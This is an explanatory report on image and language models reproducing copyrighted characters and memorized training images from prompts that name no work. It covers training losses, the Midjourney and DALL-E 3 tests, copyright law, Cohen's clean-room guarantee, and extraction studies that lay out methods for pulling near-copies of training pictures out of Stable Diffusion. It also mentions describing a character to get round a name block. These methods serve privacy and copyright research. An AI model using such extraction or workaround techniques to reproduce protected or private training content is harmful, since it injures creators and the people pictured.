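# Generative models reproducing copyrighted characters and memorized content from generic prompts

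## How generators learn from existing works, and what copyright protects

Generative models are programs that learn to produce images, video or text from very large collections of existing pictures and writing, much of it under copyright. Much of their output is new, but they sometimes produce a recognizable character or a near-copy of a photograph that the user didn't ask for. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the keywords "videogame, plumber" were enough to make image generators consistently draw Mario, the Nintendo character. Those keywords are a generic prompt, meaning one that describes a kind of thing without naming a work, character, author or source. Mario's appearance depends on how developers train such models, and its legal significance depends on copyright, which covers more than exact duplicates.

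### Image generators

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Training one takes a great many captioned pictures, which developers have mostly taken from the web. LAION is a widely used public source. Developers who train on its datasets must download the pictures separately, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of how AI training uses protected works. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a publicly downloadable image generator, told the Office that it had trained the model on a filtered subset of two billion image-caption pairs. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers assemble many large datasets without explicit consent or clear licensing records.

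Each training step begins with one picture, stored as an array of numbers $x_0$, and its caption $y$. The program mixes the picture with random noise. Shi and colleagues describe the mixing as a chain of small steps, each of which shrinks the previous image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine into one formula, so the program can jump straight to any noise level $t$:

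$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of random Gaussian numbers, the same size as the picture. At low $t$ the picture is almost intact, and at the highest $t$ hardly anything of it remains. A neural network then receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

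$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y),\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\,t,\,c(y)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\epsilon_\theta(\cdot)$ is the network's prediction. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption $y$ into the vectors $c(y)$. The double bars and exponent denote the sum of squared differences over the whole array, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over picture-caption pairs, noise samples and noise levels. After each batch of examples, the program shifts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

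Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, since removing the right noise leaves $x_0$. When the noise is heavy, the network relies mostly on the caption and what it has learned from pictures with similar captions. Any word in the caption can serve as a cue. If pictures of Mario have captions that contain his name and also "videogame" or "plumber", all of those words become cues for the same cap and moustache, because the loss does not distinguish a word that names the subject from one that only appears near the name.

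To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, puts the user's prompt where the caption was, and removes predicted noise step by step. It looks nothing up in the training set. Results made this way often follow the prompt only loosely, so many systems add classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the prompt's influence and that He and colleagues credit to Ho and Salimans (2021). During training the program blanks some of the captions, and the same network thereby learns to predict noise without any text. At each generation step it makes both predictions and combines them:

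$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

In this formula $\varnothing$ is the blank caption, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise estimate that the program uses. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale $w$ multiplies that change. With $w=1$ the program uses the prediction for the prompt as it is. The values usual in practice are larger and push the estimate further in the direction of that change. This makes images for one prompt less varied and draws them toward whatever training tied most strongly to its words. A negative prompt, which is text that steers the generator away from what it describes, is encoded and used in place of $\varnothing$.

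Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion with straighter paths from noise to picture. Others generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Shi and colleagues caution that most research on protecting works has used diffusion models, and that nobody yet knows whether the other families have the same weaknesses. Results from Stable Diffusion may not apply to every current product.

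### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the training loss:

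$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}\big)$$

The passage has $n$ tokens, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token given the tokens before it. A correct token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if the model gave it a low one. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few", then does the same for each later token, and repeats this over an enormous number of other passages.

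The system writes by picking a next token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Many systems pick at random among the probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce a copied passage on one run and not on the next. The number of copied outputs therefore depends on how many times the experimenter runs the prompt.

### Memorization, extraction and unrequested reproduction

Developers want a model that generalizes, meaning it does well on material outside its training set. But both loss formulas measure only closeness to the training examples, and a perfect match gets the best score. The Copyright Office observes that training does not appear to be inherently restricted to any level of abstraction, so a learned pattern may be as broad as the look of oil paint or as narrow as a single sentence. It cites a test of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless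 green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent, and it gave each later word more than 90 percent. The sentence is deliberate nonsense, so grammar and meaning can hardly account for those probabilities.

Some developers dispute that models hold copies of their training data. Google told the Copyright Office that no such copy is present in the model, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued from size, noting that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the images in the LAION-2B dataset take up roughly 80,000 gigabytes. That is about two bytes of weights per image. The model therefore can't store every image, but it could still store a small number of them accurately.

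Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) discuss a picture of the second sort in *The Files are in the Computer*. Researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and the model produced a slightly grainier and shifted copy of a photograph of her from its training set. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this conclusive evidence that the weights encode the photograph, since many other portraits would have suited the prompt, and it is hard to see another explanation. OpenAI accepts that language models occasionally memorize text, though it calls this a bug.

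Memorization occurs when a model retains specific training content in a form that lets someone reproduce it. Extraction is the use of prompts designed to get memorized content out of a model. Unrequested reproduction occurs when an output contains protected or memorized content that the prompt did not ask for.

Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a specific piece of training data only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Many outputs that worry the owner of a character don't meet this strict test. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a set of pictures that DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, made of the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Vader is immediately recognizable, but no training picture shows such a scene, so they count the result as generalization. They allow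 that the helmet alone might closely match some training image, but researchers usually compare whole images. The user in that case wanted Vader. A user who types "videogame, plumber" and gets Mario in a new pose may not have wanted him, but a study that counts only near-copies would not count that image as copying either.

### What copyright covers

US law gives a copyright owner exclusive rights to reproduce the work, to distribute, perform and display it to the public, and to prepare derivative works from it. To prove infringement, the owner must show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work, a test the Copyright Office takes from a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The defendant may still have a defense, most importantly fair use. The Office's study is a pre-publication version, and even a final version would not be binding law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's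 *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), a law-firm commentary. However, the study's account of the basic elements of infringement restates established case law.

Copyright protects expression, but Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, concept or principle, in whatever form a work presents it. Anyone may use the idea of a plumber as the hero of a video game. A plumber with a bushy moustache, blue overalls and a red cap with an M on it comes close to Nintendo's particular expression of that idea. The line between idea and expression is often arguable, and a single picture can contain both protected and unprotected material. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the most prominent similarities between the original photograph of Lotz and the copy are in her face and hair, which the photographer did not create. The copyright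 covers the photographer's choices, such as lighting, framing and focal depth.

A partial or altered copy can still infringe the reproduction right if it is substantially similar to the original in its protected elements. Courts judge similarity from the standpoint of an ordinary observer who compares the two works, and no numerical threshold reliably predicts the outcome. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast a ruling that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film with another that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as the test by He and colleagues of whether a generated figure is similar enough for a viewer to recognize an existing character. They treat recognition as a sign of higher legal risk in many jurisdictions, not as proof of infringement. Even a perfect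 copy may be lawful if the text is in the public domain, the owner has licensed it, or it was never protectable, like an alphabetical list of the fifty states.

Copyright can protect a character separately from any single picture of it, so a new drawing of Mario can infringe even if it matches no earlier drawing of him. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a dispute over replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court asked whether a character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, whether it stays recognizable wherever it appears, and whether it is especially distinctive. Mario would presumably pass this test, unlike an unspecified plumber. Drawing on the legal scholar Matthew Sag, He and colleagues describe characters as "abstractly" protected content, which functions for a model like a general concept that can take many poses, sizes and variations.

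Neither element of infringement concerns the copier's state of mind. Under section 501(a) of the Copyright Act, anyone who violates an exclusive right is an infringer, and in 1976 a federal court held George Harrison liable after finding that he had subconsciously copied a melody. Innocence mostly affects the remedy. Under section 504(c)(2), a court may lower the minimum statutory award from $750 to $200 per work if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the act infringed. Different rules govern responsibility for copies that someone else makes.

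Copyright infringement requires copying. A person who invents a moustached plumber without ever having encountered Mario does not infringe, however close the likeness. A developer whose training set contains pictures of Mario can hardly claim independent creation, even if the user who typed the prompt has never heard of him. The Copyright Office considers that near-exact film stills, copyrightable characters and news text in a model's output likely infringe the reproduction right, but it left the question of who is liable to a later part of its study.

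## What a user expects when the prompt names no work

What the user wanted matters little to whether an output infringes, but it matters a lot to whether the generator worked properly. A person who types "Mario" and gets Mario has no complaint, but a person who types a generic prompt such as "videogame, plumber" would normally expect a plumber nobody has drawn before. Users take this expectation for granted, so hardly anyone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse adds that it shouldn't be someone else's picture.

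One can therefore argue that unrequested reproduction fails the user as well as the work's owner, because the system has not done what the user meant. The argument has four premises: the user asks for a kind of thing, expects a new instance of it, receives a protected one, and can't tell that it is protected. These premises hold for some prompts but not others, so we start with prompts that people have tried.

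### The tests of Midjourney and DALL-E 3

In late 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on several large Hollywood films, began trying short prompts on version 6 of Midjourney, a subscription image generator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, then joined him. Their article *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, describes what they found.

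Southen's early prompts named what he wanted. Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024) reprints one that gave the actor Joaquin Phoenix, the film *Joker* and its year, and asked for a "screenshot from a movie". Midjourney returned a picture that Marcus found suspiciously close to a well-known still. A prompt like that can show what a model has retained, but the picture was what Southen had asked for.

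He and Marcus then left titles and names out of their prompts. Midjourney still produced recognizable pictures of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian, a helmeted bounty hunter from *Star Wars*, along with characters from other films and games. They also found that the single word "screencap" was enough to produce whole film frames. On DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, the prompt "animated toys" produced many familiar characters. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the DALL-E 3 prompt "animated sponge" produced SpongeBob SquarePants.

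*Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024), a comment from the European policy group Open Future, calls these prompts generic, but some are more generic than others. "Screencap" names no film, but it means a still taken from existing footage, so a user who types it has asked for something that at least looks like a copy. "Video game plumber" is more generic because it doesn't refer to a source, though like "animated sponge" it describes a kind of character with one very famous example. "Outer space bounty hunter" describes a stock figure of science fiction, and "animated toys" specifies almost nothing. The more pictures that would fit a prompt, the harder it is to say that the user should have expected a particular one.

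Over two weeks, Marcus and Southen collected hundreds of examples of recognizable characters. They do not report how many prompts they tried or how many images they discarded, so a reader can't calculate a rate. They call near-verbatim outputs from language models "existence proofs", and the term also fits their images, which show that copying happens but not how often. Marcus and Southen did, in a sense, pick the striking cases, but a few such cases are enough to refute the claim that copying requires a user who asks for it.

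Other people soon got similar results. For Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, the editor Avram Piltch tested six services with four prompts that contained no names. He also reported the images that resembled nothing in particular.

| Service | "video game plumber" | "video game hedgehog" | "outer space bounty hunter" | "animated toys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Mario | Sonic | Boba Fett in one of four images, another Mandalorian in a second | Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story* in one image |
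| Bing (DALL-E 3) | Mario | Sonic | No match | R2-D2 and an apparent *Cars* character |
| ChatGPT (DALL-E 3) | Mario | Sonic | No match | No match |
| Google's search generator | Mario | Sonic in some images | Boba Fett | Mostly no match, Lego figures a few times |
| Meta AI | People in Mario or Luigi outfits | No match | One vague resemblance | No match |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Mario | No match | No match | No match |

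All six services returned Mario or his clothes for the plumber, while only two gave a clear Boba Fett, the *Star Wars* character Piltch expected for the bounty hunter. This fits the idea that the riskiest prompts are narrow descriptions that match one famous character. The evidence is thin, because Piltch judged the likenesses by eye and did not say how many times he ran each prompt. He was also not fully independent, since he was in touch with Marcus and Southen while they were writing and took three of the four prompts from them. Marcus claimed only that Piltch had replicated "the gist" of the results, which seems fair. For "animated toys", Meta's generator returned toys that Piltch could not trace to any known character, so the prompt does not always produce a copy. All of these systems date from around the start of 2024, and a study by He and colleagues has since examined the effect more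 systematically.

Midjourney responded by banning Southen. According to Marcus, it did so and wiped his history on the day of his first report, then banned him again when he opened new accounts. The company also added a clause to its terms that forbids using the service "to try to violate" others' intellectual property rights. The Decoder reports that the new terms made users responsible for their images, and that Midjourney threatened to "find you and collect that money" if it had to pay fines. A ban on trying to infringe fits the *Joker* prompt reasonably well, but it hardly applies to a person who types "animated toys" without trying to get anything in particular.

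### Whether an unrequested copy is a mistake

Defenders of the generators can argue that the prompt implied the famous character without naming it. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News argued about this after ChatGPT answered a request for "an archeologist adventurer who wears a hat and uses a bullwhip" with what looked like Indiana Jones. The commenter MgB2 objected that the prompt left the archeologist's sex, ethnicity, period and kind of hat open, and didn't call for Harrison Ford's face. Another commenter replied that just about anyone would have guessed Indiana Jones in a game of charades. Someone else, who knew the films well, had pictured a chubby cartoon figure with a moustache and spectacles. These anonymous comments show that people disagree about what the prompt implies, but not how common each view is.

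A description can be enough to identify Indiana Jones without being a request for him, so the charades reply establishes less than it seems to. Charades players know there is an existing answer to guess, but a person who commissions a drawing may want the type of character rather than the individual. Comics have many adventurers who plainly owe something to Indiana Jones and are still separate characters. The reply does apply to prompts that combine many of one character's distinctive details. Someone who specifies the red cap, the letter M, the moustache and the blue overalls is asking for Mario without naming him.

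Sothatsit, another commenter on the site, pointed out that the familiar result is only a default and is easy to change. Adding "Indian female" to the archeologist prompt produced an entirely new character, so a user who wants something else should write a more specific prompt. This is sensible advice for users who recognize the default, but a user who doesn't recognize the figure has no reason to think it needs changing.

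Some users do want the famous character. Most could simply name it, but on a service that blocks names, a description may be the only way to ask. When Piltch asked ChatGPT for Mickey Mouse, it refused and offered to create "an original character" instead. After such a message, a user could reasonably type "video game plumber" either to get Mario or, taking the offer at face value, to get a new character. The prompt alone doesn't show which the user wants, and none of these tests measured how common each kind of user is. Piltch, like Marcus and Southen, was looking for copies when he typed his prompts.

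Still, when a prompt is ambiguous, a system has good reason to favor something new. A user who wanted Mario will notice the mistake at once and can ask again, but a user who wanted something new and gets a protected work may publish it.

Marcus and Southen argue that users expect novel images because of how companies present image generators. An image search returns a link that the user can follow to check whether the picture belongs to a stock agency or is in the public domain. A generator returns a picture with no source, and they say the "invited inference" is that the work is original and free to use. They found no warning that a specific output might infringe, apart from language in the terms of service. Their argument seems sound for a finished picture that a user might put in an advertisement, but weaker for somebody who types prompts for fun and would be happy to see Sonic.

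It is easy to tell that a user has received something protected when the image shows Mario, but harder in borderline cases. Meta's pictures of ordinary people in Mario's clothes, often of a different sex or race, copy his costume but not his face. Marcus and Southen "assume" that the characters they found are under copyright and trademark. That is a safe assumption for Darth Vader, but they identified the characters by recognizing them, not through legal analysis.

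Everyone knows Mario and can discard an image of him, which is the most obvious objection to the premise that users can't tell when an output copies an existing work. Marcus and Southen quote an X user who answered this objection with a hypothetical. A user asks for a sharp, beautiful photo of an otter leaping out of the water and gets what is essentially a real photograph, which a wildlife photographer waited three weeks in the rain to take and nobody would recognize. Another X user said a friend typed "man smoking cig in style of 60s" and used the result in a video, not knowing that it nearly duplicated a Getty Images photograph of Paul McCartney.

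A reader of the article objected that the otter was a bad example, because a model could hardly retain a photograph that occurs only once in its training data. Most of the documented copies are of famous characters, whom users can recognize. The user's complaint is strongest when the copied work is obscure, but the only evidence here of such copying is one imaginary case and one secondhand story. The McCartney story suggests that some images fall in between, being common online but unfamiliar to most people.

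A reverse image search might reveal the source. Marcus and Southen report that one X user tried this with Google's tool and ChatGPT, with "mixed (but not zero) success", and they doubt that it would work as well for newer or less famous material. Finding the source would not settle the user's legal position. David Holz, the head of Midjourney, has said that developers have no registry for looking up who owns a picture, and Open Future agrees that he has a point. A user checking a single output has no such registry either. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, concludes that users have no feasible, general way to determine with confidence whether an output infringes.

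### How training loses the expectation

Neither training loss contains a term for originality. A short calculation shows what follows for a generic prompt. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the share of training items with description $x$ that are the particular item $y$, and let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces $y$ from that description. The average loss of a language model then splits into two parts:

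$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the data, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. A diffusion model's squared-error loss has the same ideal solution. Suppose nine in ten training pictures with "videogame" and "plumber" in the caption show Mario. A model with the lowest possible loss would then draw Mario nine times in ten. Some Hacker News commenters called the Indiana Jones picture overfitting, and one replied that it was just fitting, which is closer to the truth when one character dominates a description.

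A real model can't store all of its training data, so much of its output is new, but only as a by-product of that limit. No training example taught the model that a caption without a name calls for something outside the data. When a user asks for a plumber and implicitly wants a new character, nothing in the data corresponds to that wish, and the model receives the same prompt it would receive without it.

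Developers could add the missing preference later, when they tune a model on people's ratings of its outputs, but the ratings would reflect it only if the raters noticed the copying. A rater who sees a crisp, well-composed picture of an otter has no way of knowing that it is a copy of someone's photograph, and may well prefer it to a clumsier image that isn't copied.

A developer can also write the preference down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for model behavior. The 2025 edition includes respect for creators and their rights among the rules that neither users nor outside developers can override. Such a rule could keep Mario out of an answer whether or not the user asked for him, but it is meant to protect owners, not to give users something new. A near-copy of a photograph whose copyright had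 expired would violate nobody's rights, but a user who wanted a new picture still wouldn't have one.

### Cohen's blameless user

Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, tries to state mathematically what a provider could promise to a careful user. No provider can promise that its model will never reproduce protected work, because a user can paste in a passage and ask the model to print it, and that copying is plainly the user's doing. Cohen therefore wants a guarantee for blameless users, meaning people who do not induce the copying, but it is hard to say who they are without knowing what they intend.

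An earlier proposal by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, near access-freeness, compares the actual model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work $c$, and does not mention users. On a prompt $x$, the actual model may produce something substantially similar to $c$ at most $2^{k_x}$ times as often as the safe model. If the safe model would almost never produce such output and $k_x$ is small, the actual model will rarely produce it either.

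Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still copy word for word. His construction stores each training work in a table under its unprotected ideas and returns the work when a prompt contains those ideas. Without naming any work, a user could ask for rhyming advice about getting through life, facing fear and loneliness, and taking charge of one's actions, and receive the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The bound doesn't prevent this because $k_x$ depends on the prompt and is useless for this one. Cohen also shows that even a fixed, small $k$ allows a user to reconstruct the training data over many prompts. He calls a training method "tainted" if it lets a user copy works whose expression the user does not know. The table example is artificial, and he grants that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

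His own definition borrows from clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. A team receives a description of what a product does, never sees the product, and builds its own version. Any similarity must then be independent creation. Cohen applies the same idea to the training set $D$. For a protected work $c$, he imagines removing $c$ and everything that derives from it, training the model again, and letting the same user work with the result in the same way. The user is $\beta$-blameless if, for every protected work $c$ and whatever the user happens to know,

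$$\tau_{-c}\big(\mathrm{SubSim}(\mathcal{C}_{-D}\cup\{c\});\ \mathrm{aux}\big)\le\beta$$

Here $\tau_{-c}$ is the probability distribution of the user's final work in the imagined clean room, and $\mathrm{aux}$ is everything the user knows from outside the model, which may include the work itself. $\mathcal{C}_{-D}$ is the set of protected works that have left no trace in the training data, and $\mathrm{SubSim}$ is the set of everything substantially similar to the works in its brackets. In words, the user would hardly ever produce a copy with a model that had no access to the original. Cohen leaves substantial similarity for the law to determine and does not try to compute it.

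A person who types "videogame, plumber" and keeps the first picture is blameless under this test, because a generator trained without any trace of Mario would be unlikely to draw a plumber who matches Nintendo's. Read literally, the definition can also clear a person who types only "Mario", since a model trained without Mario could do little with the name. Users are to blame when they supply the protected expression themselves, for instance by pasting in text or by describing the character down to the letter on his cap. The definition therefore avoids the dispute about what users secretly want. It also protects some people who wanted the copy, which Cohen accepts because he would rather protect too many users than too few.

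A training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user copies any protected work with probability at most $\kappa$ when working with the real model. Cohen proves that this holds under two conditions. Training must satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. And the dataset must be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. The bound is then

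$$\kappa=\big(e^{\varepsilon}N_D+1\big)\beta+N_D\,\delta$$

where $N_D$ is the number of protected works that have left a trace in the data. The proof is short. In a golden dataset, removing a work and its derivatives removes at most one item, so the real probability of copying that work is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta+\delta$. Adding this up over all $N_D$ works, plus another $\beta$ for works outside the data, gives the formula.

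With $\varepsilon=5$ and 200,000 protected works, $e^{\varepsilon}N_D$ is about 30 million. A user writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying would need a $\beta$ of about three in a billion, even with $\delta$ at zero. Cohen's figure for this example is about one in a million, which appears to leave out the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, so the value needed for the toast is near the lower end of that range. He describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest, but expects that extra assumptions could improve the bound considerably, since a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

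The golden-data condition rules out Mario almost by definition, because a golden dataset may contain at most one picture that derives from him, and a collection taken from the web contains a great many. Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless", but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible, though expensive. That might be enough to adapt an existing model to a narrower task. The guarantee still holds for any individual work that meets the condition, so in a model trained with differential privacy it could cover the otter photograph but not Mario.

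Blamelessness is also impossible to check, even for the user, because nobody can observe what they would have made with a model that was never trained. Cohen has to assume that attentive people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they have encountered. He admits he has no good argument for this, but writes that he "can't shake the belief that I could do it".

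## Near-copies of training images, from extraction studies to everyday prompts

The otter photograph that Marcus and Southen discuss is hypothetical, and a generator that copies Mario does not necessarily copy obscure pictures. The evidence on obscure pictures comes from research on near-copies, which are outputs that match one training item closely enough for a person to see the copying. Most of the early research used captions from the training data as prompts. More recently, one group found that plain product names, which a shopper might type, often produced near-copies too.

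### Prompting with captions from the training data

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated one image for each of 9,000 captions drawn at random from a set of 12 million LAION pictures that the developer had used in the final rounds of training. They looked for objects, in the foreground or background, that also appeared in a training picture and were identical apart from minor changes such as cropping. A copy-detection network called SSCD scored each image's similarity to its closest match in the set. About 170 images, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5.

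The researchers saw a lot of copying above that score, but they don't present every one of the 170 as a copy. They still think their figure is too low, because they searched less than 0.6 percent of the training data and the model also reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

Each match was between a generated image and a training picture other than the one whose caption had served as the prompt. Sometimes a short phrase in the prompt was responsible. When a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", one particular sofa appeared about 20 percent of the time, although the phrase doesn't mention a sofa.

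Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set a stricter standard and searched where copies were most likely. (Later papers usually cite this study under the name of Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors.) They assumed an adversary who knows the captions of some training pictures, because they wanted to measure the worst case for privacy. Their test of Stable Diffusion had four steps:

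1. They looked for the training pictures with the most near-duplicates. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and compared the lists. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated examples.
2. They generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all, each from different random noise.
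3. They searched each batch of 500 for a clique, meaning a group in which every image nearly matches every other. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so a clique of ten or more suggested that the model was repeating something it had memorized. To avoid false matches between images that merely shared a gray background, they cut each image into 16 tiles and compared two images by the pair of tiles that differed most.
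4. They ranked the suspected images by how tight the cliques were and compared them with the actual training pictures.

For the last step they used the distance

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two images, $d$ is the number of values in each, and the result lies between 0 and 1. They counted an image as extracted if this distance was at most 0.15, and 94 images passed. When they went through the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye, they found 13 more near-copies that had missed the threshold. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.

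Under this strict standard, the researchers did not count the model's recognizable image of Barack Obama because it was not close to any training image. Of the images they did count, 58 percent were photographs of a recognizable person, 17 percent were products for sale, and 14 percent were logos or posters.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a method that needs much less computation. He noticed that a memorized caption produces a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while other captions start with a blur, so he screened the captions of the 2 million most duplicated pictures with one step each. He kept the 30,000 most suspicious captions and checked whether the images they produced from different random starts shared the same edges. In the first version of Stable Diffusion he found 153 copies. In 71 cases the output matched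 the picture that belonged to the caption, and in 37 it matched a different training picture.

The remaining 45 were copies except in one region. One, for instance, reproduced a furniture photograph but changed the color of the carpet. Webster called these "template verbatims". The general term is template memorization, which means reproducing the part that many near-identical training images share. Webster traced these copies to online shops, which publish one photograph in many variants.

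| Study | Prompts | Images per prompt | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 random training captions | 1 | About 170 images with a high similarity score |
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 captions of the most duplicated pictures | 500 | 109 near-copies |
| Webster | 30,000 captions, screened from 2 million | 4 for screening, 500 for the likeliest | 153 copies, 45 of them templates |

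None of these counts estimates how often ordinary users receive copies. Dividing 109 by 350,000 gives about three captions in 10,000, but users don't type those captions, and few would run the same prompt 500 times. Testing those captions and generating 500 images from each raises the count. The clique test lowers it, because it misses captions that yield a copy in only five of 500 images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly notes that earlier extraction methods relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering.

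The 1.88 percent figure is the closest to a rate of copying, since the captions were chosen at random and each was tried only once. But Somepalli and colleagues warn that training captions may produce more copying than other prompts, and that there is no standard sample of "typical" prompts for comparison. They add that experienced users often borrow phrases common in LAION, such as "35mm" or an artist's name. Webster's view was that copying "appears to happen very rarely".

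### Why some pictures come back

Pictures that generators copy tend to occur many times in the training data. In the set that Somepalli and colleagues searched, a random picture occurred 11.6 times on average, while pictures that closely matched an output occurred 34.1 times. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, though the researchers had searched only among heavily duplicated pictures.

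Generators sometimes copy pictures that appear only once in their training data. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google generator with more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual pictures. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's size, its longer training and its smaller dataset.

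The researchers tested the effect of removing duplicates from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny images. About a million images generated after training on the full collection included copies of 1,280 training images. After the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, that number fell 23 percent, to 986. They expect a larger effect in models like Stable Diffusion, where copying is more strongly correlated with duplication.

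Somepalli and colleagues point out that duplication matters when some pictures occur far more often than others. If a developer instead copied every picture in a dataset 1,000 times and trained for the same number of steps, the resulting model should be the same as before. Captions also matter. Webster found that exact copies came disproportionately from pictures whose captions were duplicated along with them, so the model was trained repeatedly on the same pairing of words and image.

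Developers have since removed many duplicates. The developer of Stable Diffusion 2 did so with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that is similar for similar-looking images. Webster still found 21 templates in that version, but few if any exact copies (his table lists 4, though he writes that there were none). *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), a study of ways to reduce memorization, examines only templates for Stable Diffusion 2 because verbatim copies are much rarer in that model.

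Much of the research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, often with a standard set of 500 prompts. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), only 86 of those prompts consistently return a near-identical copy of a training picture across random starts. Findings about exact copies therefore rest on few prompts and an old model. Templates are more relevant to current use because they survived deduplication.

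### Product photographs with interchangeable designs

Print-on-demand shops sell shirts, blankets and phone cases in many designs. A shop's software places each design on an existing photograph of the product, so the shop doesn't photograph each version. One photograph of a living room may therefore appear in many listings, with different art above the same sofa. The listing titles also follow a pattern, with a description of the design followed by the name of the product.

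A small calculation shows why this leads to copying. Let $f$ be the fixed part of a product picture, $v$ the printed design, and $c$ the product phrase in the caption. The share of each combination in the training data is

$$q(f,v\mid c)=q(f\mid c)\;q(v\mid f,c)$$

If shops use only five photographs for a product, $f$ has five possible values, however many designs there are. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce those five backgrounds exactly and vary only the design. Deduplication doesn't help much because it compares whole pictures, so a thousand listings, each with a different design, can all pass as different pictures even though they all show the same sofa.

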